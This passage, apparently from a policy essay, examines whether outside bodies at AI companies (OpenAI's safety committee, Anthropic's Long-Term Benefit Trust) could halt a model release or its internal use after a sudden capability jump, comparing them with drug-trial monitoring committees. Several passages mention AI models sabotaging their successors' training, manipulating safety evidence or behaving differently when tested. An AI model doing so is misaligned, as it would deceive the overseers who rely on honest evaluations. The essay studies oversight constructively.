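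| Company | Who controls it | Purpose of the controlling body or its funds | Outside investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company | A foundation that appoints most directors | A stable basis for the business, medical research, and humanitarian and social causes | Yes |
| Hershey, a US chocolate maker | A trust with about 80% of the votes | To support a school and its students | Yes |
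| Bosch, a German engineering group | A trust with about 93% of the votes | To support the founder's charitable priorities | No |
| Patagonia, a US clothing company | A trust with all the voting shares | Environmental causes | No |

Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors whom guardians could harm. Fried and Reiter exclude Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the charitable work of their controlling bodies depends on profits. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other goals ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation protects the company from takeovers and needs the company's dividends to pay for research.

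This is a good reason not to treat Novo Nordisk as proof that guardians can safely block profitable products, since its foundation rarely has a reason to block one. But Ben & Jerry's fits Fried and Reiter's definition badly. Its mission probably helped to sell ice cream in 2000, and they write that nobody then would have imagined a "civil war" with Unilever over Israel. The sharp conflict developed later, under different directors. A foundation with "humanitarian and social purposes" could change in the same way, so the success of many Danish companies under foundation control should carry some weight in judging how often such arrangements fail.

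OpenAI has moved some way towards the Novo Nordisk model, because its Foundation's grants now depend partly on the Foundation's stake in the company. That makes a damaging clash with investors less likely.

### Letting investors dismiss the guardians

Fried and Reiter favour an investor override, which they call a "kill switch". They use Anthropic's original failsafe as their example because their paper appeared before the company changed its share structure to go public.

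They expect an override to work mostly by deterrence. Guardians who could lose their positions would still push the company in their preferred direction but, as Fried told Gioino, "they can't go too far". Investors would save the override for guardians who were behaving unreasonably. They would hesitate to use it when humanity was really at risk, partly for fear of public criticism or government intervention.

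There is little evidence for this yet. Anthropic has avoided a public crisis, but that might be because of its youth, the people in charge or something else. Ben & Jerry's also avoided one for two decades, with no override.

A more basic problem is that a body cannot stop a profitable release if it yields whenever investors object. Fried and Reiter partly accept this, writing that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. Their answer depends on investors recognising a real danger in time. Before a release, the evidence is usually a contested test result, like the figures that left METR and Anthropic unsure whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Investors would have to weigh an uncertain harm, mostly to other people, against a definite loss of their own. Companies appointed guardians because they did not trust investors to make that choice well.

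An investor override weakens a committee's power over short delays less than over long ones, because investors need time to organise a vote. A committee could finish a month's extra testing before the vote took place, but a year's delay would give investors plenty of time. Unilever had no formal override, yet it undid the Ben and Jerry's directors' decision on Israel in eleven months.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would help the public much, because competitors would carry on, which is roughly the reason Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and advise regulators not to rely on companies doing so voluntarily. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, and according to Gioino neither adopted guardians.

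## How quickly these bodies could act after a sudden jump in capability

A sudden jump in capability is a gain that takes weeks when earlier gains of that size took a year or more. Unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, outside members at an AI company might have only a few weeks to act after such a jump. They would have to learn of it, meet, get evidence they trusted and give an order before the company started using the model.

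### The pace of releases in late 2026

Google DeepMind has released models the fastest. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra by 3 September, held back GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, roughly ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by 10 February. In late October, Mowshowitz described customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, so Anthropic had released three successors in under nine months, not counting its other models.

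Most of these releases were probably modest improvements that needed little attention from outsiders. But a committee that met once a quarter would have met at most once while Google DeepMind released four models.

Much less is known about how long staff use a model before customers do, because companies rarely publish the date when internal use began. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to its directors in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023, at least about six months later. With GPT-6 Astra, four weeks passed between the first warning and the release, and staff were already working with the model before then. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that a company could realistically release a model five weeks after an alarming test result.

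### What Delaware law allows

OpenAI, its Foundation and Anthropic are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets a board act quickly. Directors can meet by telephone or video. The law sets no notice period for special meetings, so companies usually set one in their bylaws, often 24 hours. A meeting normally needs a majority of the directors, and a majority of those present decides.

A board or board committee can also act without meeting if every member agrees in writing, including by email. The written consent that set out the Safety and Security Committee's powers, for instance, is dated a Sunday. But if four of the committee's five members wanted to halt a release and the fifth refused to sign, the four would have to hold a meeting and outvote the fifth.

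Stockholders' meetings are slower, since Delaware requires at least ten days' notice. But unless the company's charter forbids it, stockholders with enough votes can act by written consent, which does not have to be unanimous. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so its signature would be enough. Public companies often forbid written consent to make hostile takeovers harder. Even under such a ban, the trust could waive the notice for a meeting at which it was the only voter, if the charter or bylaws let it call one.

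Once the trustees had agreed on a name, they could probably replace a director in an afternoon, but four trustees can split evenly. Filling the designated seat could take longer because their choice could go to an employee vote. Anthropic now has public stockholders, so it must report a director's removal or arrival within four business days, and a private disagreement about a model could become news before the company had settled it.

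The new director's vote could decide the outcome only if a simple majority were enough, since the trust's four directors make up 57% of the board. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board on matters listed in a secret agreement. The trust's directors would have been one vote short of 61%. loops did not find that rule in the September 2026 version.

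Directors also have to get the question of a release onto their agenda. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, quoted Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, who had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for the board to decide on releases. The trustees cannot decide the matter themselves, because the prospectus denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Outside investors could do little within weeks. Sharma found that investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year.

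### Five weeks, day by day

Suppose that on day 0, tests show that a new model is far better at AI research than any earlier one. The company wants to give most of its staff access on day 7 and release the model on day 35. The outside members want three weeks of independent tests before either happens.

The example assumes that staff recognise the jump at once. Anthropic measures the doubling in its threshold for automated research partly against the fastest earlier pace over at least three generations of models. One day's result can't show that doubling directly, although the company may act on what it expects. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it might be worth adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure.

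Every duration in the next table is an assumption. The last column gives the nearest real case.

| Step | Assumed duration | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt managers confirm the result and tell the outside members | 3 days | OpenAI took a few days to assess Astra in August |
| Late managers tell them | 28 days | OpenAI's directors heard of ChatGPT after its release |
| Calling a meeting of the board or committee | 1 day | A common notice period in bylaws |
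| Independent tests | 21 days | METR spent eleven weeks on a broader question at Anthropic |
| The trustees find a new director | 28 days | A Class T seat stayed empty for over five months |
| The new director studies the evidence | 3 days | None |

The example also assumes that the outside members meet the day after they hear, that the tests start at that meeting, and that managers go ahead unless someone with authority stops them. It treats the empty Class T seat as an ordinary one, with no employee vote.

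| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic, all four Class T seats filled | Anthropic, one Class T seat empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt managers: earliest order to halt | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 36 |
| Prompt managers: decision after tests | Day 26 | Day 26 | Day 36 |
| Late managers: earliest order to halt | Day 29 | Day 30 | Day 61 |
| Late managers: decision after tests | Day 51 | Day 51 | Day 61 |

#### OpenAI

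If OpenAI's managers report promptly, Kolter's committee meets on day 4 and halts the release until the tests are complete. It also asks managers to postpone internal use. They would probably agree, since they reported the problem themselves, but the committee might not be able to force them. The tests end on day 25, and the committee decides the next day, nine days before the planned launch. The tests take 21 of the 26 days, and the legal formalities take almost none.

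Managers who report late may not be dishonest. They may think the result is a fluke, or regard internal use as research that doesn't concern the committee. The committee hears on day 28, when staff have been using the model for three weeks. It can still halt the launch on day 29, but the tests then run until day 50. The wait for the managers' report is now the longest step, and it has delayed their own launch by 16 days. A committee that can actually stop a release therefore gives managers a good reason to report early next time.

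#### Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees need an extra day because they cannot give an order themselves. If all four Class T directors are in place and share the trustees' concern, the board can halt everything on day 5. This arrangement is better than OpenAI's in one respect, because a board's authority covers the whole company. Anthropic's directors could stop internal use two days before it was due to begin, without any argument about whether that use counted as a release.

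With one seat empty, the same vote ends in a tie, and the managers can go ahead with the release. The trustees have to find a fourth director, who then has to read the evidence. The board can't vote until day 36, a day after the release. If the managers report late, the vote comes 26 days after the release, so they gain by delaying their report.

Keeping the seat filled would speed up the trust more than any change to its legal powers, because in this example finding a director takes four weeks and electing one takes almost no time. The real vacancy lasted much longer than four weeks. If the trustees had a willing candidate ready, the board could vote on day 8, one day after internal use began and 27 days before the release. Delaware law would also let the remaining Class T directors fill the vacancy, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

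Anthropic's managers could also be slow without breaking any rule. If they judged on day 3 that the model posed significantly greater risks, the policy would give them 30 days, until day 33, to write their analysis.

#### If the tests take longer

Three weeks may be too short for the tests. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI can automate research, models may be doing much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Testers would first have to rule out such manipulation. If the work took eleven weeks, as METR's study did, OpenAI's committee would decide on day 82, nearly seven weeks after the planned launch.

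That is long enough to be expensive, so Sharma suggests that a company's finance chief model a 90-day delay before the board approves any launch. Anthropic could evidently afford one. According to Mowshowitz, it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and $131 billion on hand before its share sale. Its adjusted costs were therefore about $15 billion for the quarter, so it could have covered more than eight such quarters with no revenue. A delayed model would cost it much less than losing all its revenue, because customers would keep paying for the older models. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing would matter more in a longer delay.

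### What drug trials do differently

Medicine has had outside bodies with a similar job for decades. A data monitoring committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who do not work for the company testing a drug. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, and the company does not see how the groups compare until the end. A separate statistician sends the committee these comparisons at intervals during the trial, and the committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harming people, clearly working or very unlikely to work.

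In a drug trial, the committee and the company agree on stopping rules before the results arrive. The rules have to account for repeated checks of the data, because each check is another chance to see a difference that isn't real. If a drug has no effect, one check at the usual 5% threshold gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but five evenly spaced checks raise that to about 14%. In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular method that requires much stronger evidence at early checks than at later ones. With five checks, stopping at the first requires a difference so large that chance would produce it only about once in 200,000 trials. The threshold at the last check is about 4%, and the overall rate of false alarms stays at 5%.

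In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 people at high risk of heart disease. On Thursday 30 November Pfizer's chief executive praised the drug to investors. On Saturday 2 December the monitoring committee recommended ending the trial, because 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug, but it stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that day.

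Such committees usually only advise, and the company decides. Pfizer's committee had less formal power than OpenAI's has, but it had the evidence before the managers did, and the deaths were not open to interpretation. Pfizer also could not expect to sell a drug that killed patients, since it needed a regulator's approval.

AI companies could copy two parts of this arrangement. They could automatically send the results of agreed tests to the outside members when managers get them. In the example, that would prevent the 28-day silence. They could also specify in advance which result triggers a pause. Sharma recommends that boards settle who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides it would have to record the reasons before the release.

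The comparison with drug trials is limited because the evidence differs. Deaths are easy to count, and a trial has a comparison group. AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as Apollo Research's findings on Muse Spark suggest. A trial also collects its evidence over months or years, while a jump in capability might show up in a single round of tests. Stopping a useful AI model may also help rivals much more than stopping a harmful drug does.

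Drug trials set a very strict threshold for stopping early because a false alarm can end the development of a good medicine. A two-week pause on an AI model is easy to reverse, so a company could accept a much looser threshold and a fair number of false alarms. The main limit would be the patience of staff and managers, who might start to treat frequent pauses as a formality.

### Could a power to halt cover internal use?

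The power to delay releases may not help much even if the outside members act quickly, because a company can benefit from a model that is good at AI research without selling it. In its prospectus, Anthropic treats this as central to its business. Mowshowitz reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

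A model can also pose a danger inside the company before its release. Anthropic's policy notes that the near-term risk of AI sabotage is greatest with systems that AI companies themselves use extensively, since those systems could interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence on their safety. In the example, staff would have used the model for four weeks before its release on day 35. By then it might have written part of the next model's training code, and a halt on day 29 would only keep the model from customers.

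The obvious fix is to extend the power to internal use. Anthropic's board already has that authority, so the trust needs timely notice and enough votes. At OpenAI, the committee's contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety might extend to internal use, but the committee and the managers would be better off agreeing on a rule now than arguing about it in the days after a jump in capability. One version would apply to any model that exceeds an agreed score on tests of AI research. Until the committee voted, only a small group of testers could use the model, and it could not change the code that trains other models. Because these limits would remain if nobody told the committee, managers who wanted to use the model would have a strong reason to notify the committee quickly.

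A part-time committee could not approve every experiment, and staff have to use a model to find out what it can do. Limiting the number of users and the model's permissions would mostly solve this problem, but a company could still widen access gradually without anyone calling it deployment. The rule would also miss a jump in an ability that the agreed tests did not measure.

An order to stop using a model internally would be harder to check than an order to delay its release. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but only its own people can see who is using one internally. The committee would need access records or reports from someone working inside the company, such as the embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit. Anthropic's directors would have the same difficulty confirming that managers had obeyed an order to stop.

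Managers would probably resist a power to stop internal use of a model more than a power to delay its release. When a company delays a launch, its researchers can keep using the new model, but a hold on internal use takes away their best tool while rivals keep working. The case against a hold grows stronger each week, so the committee would do better to order short holds with fixed end dates and renew them if the tests went badly.
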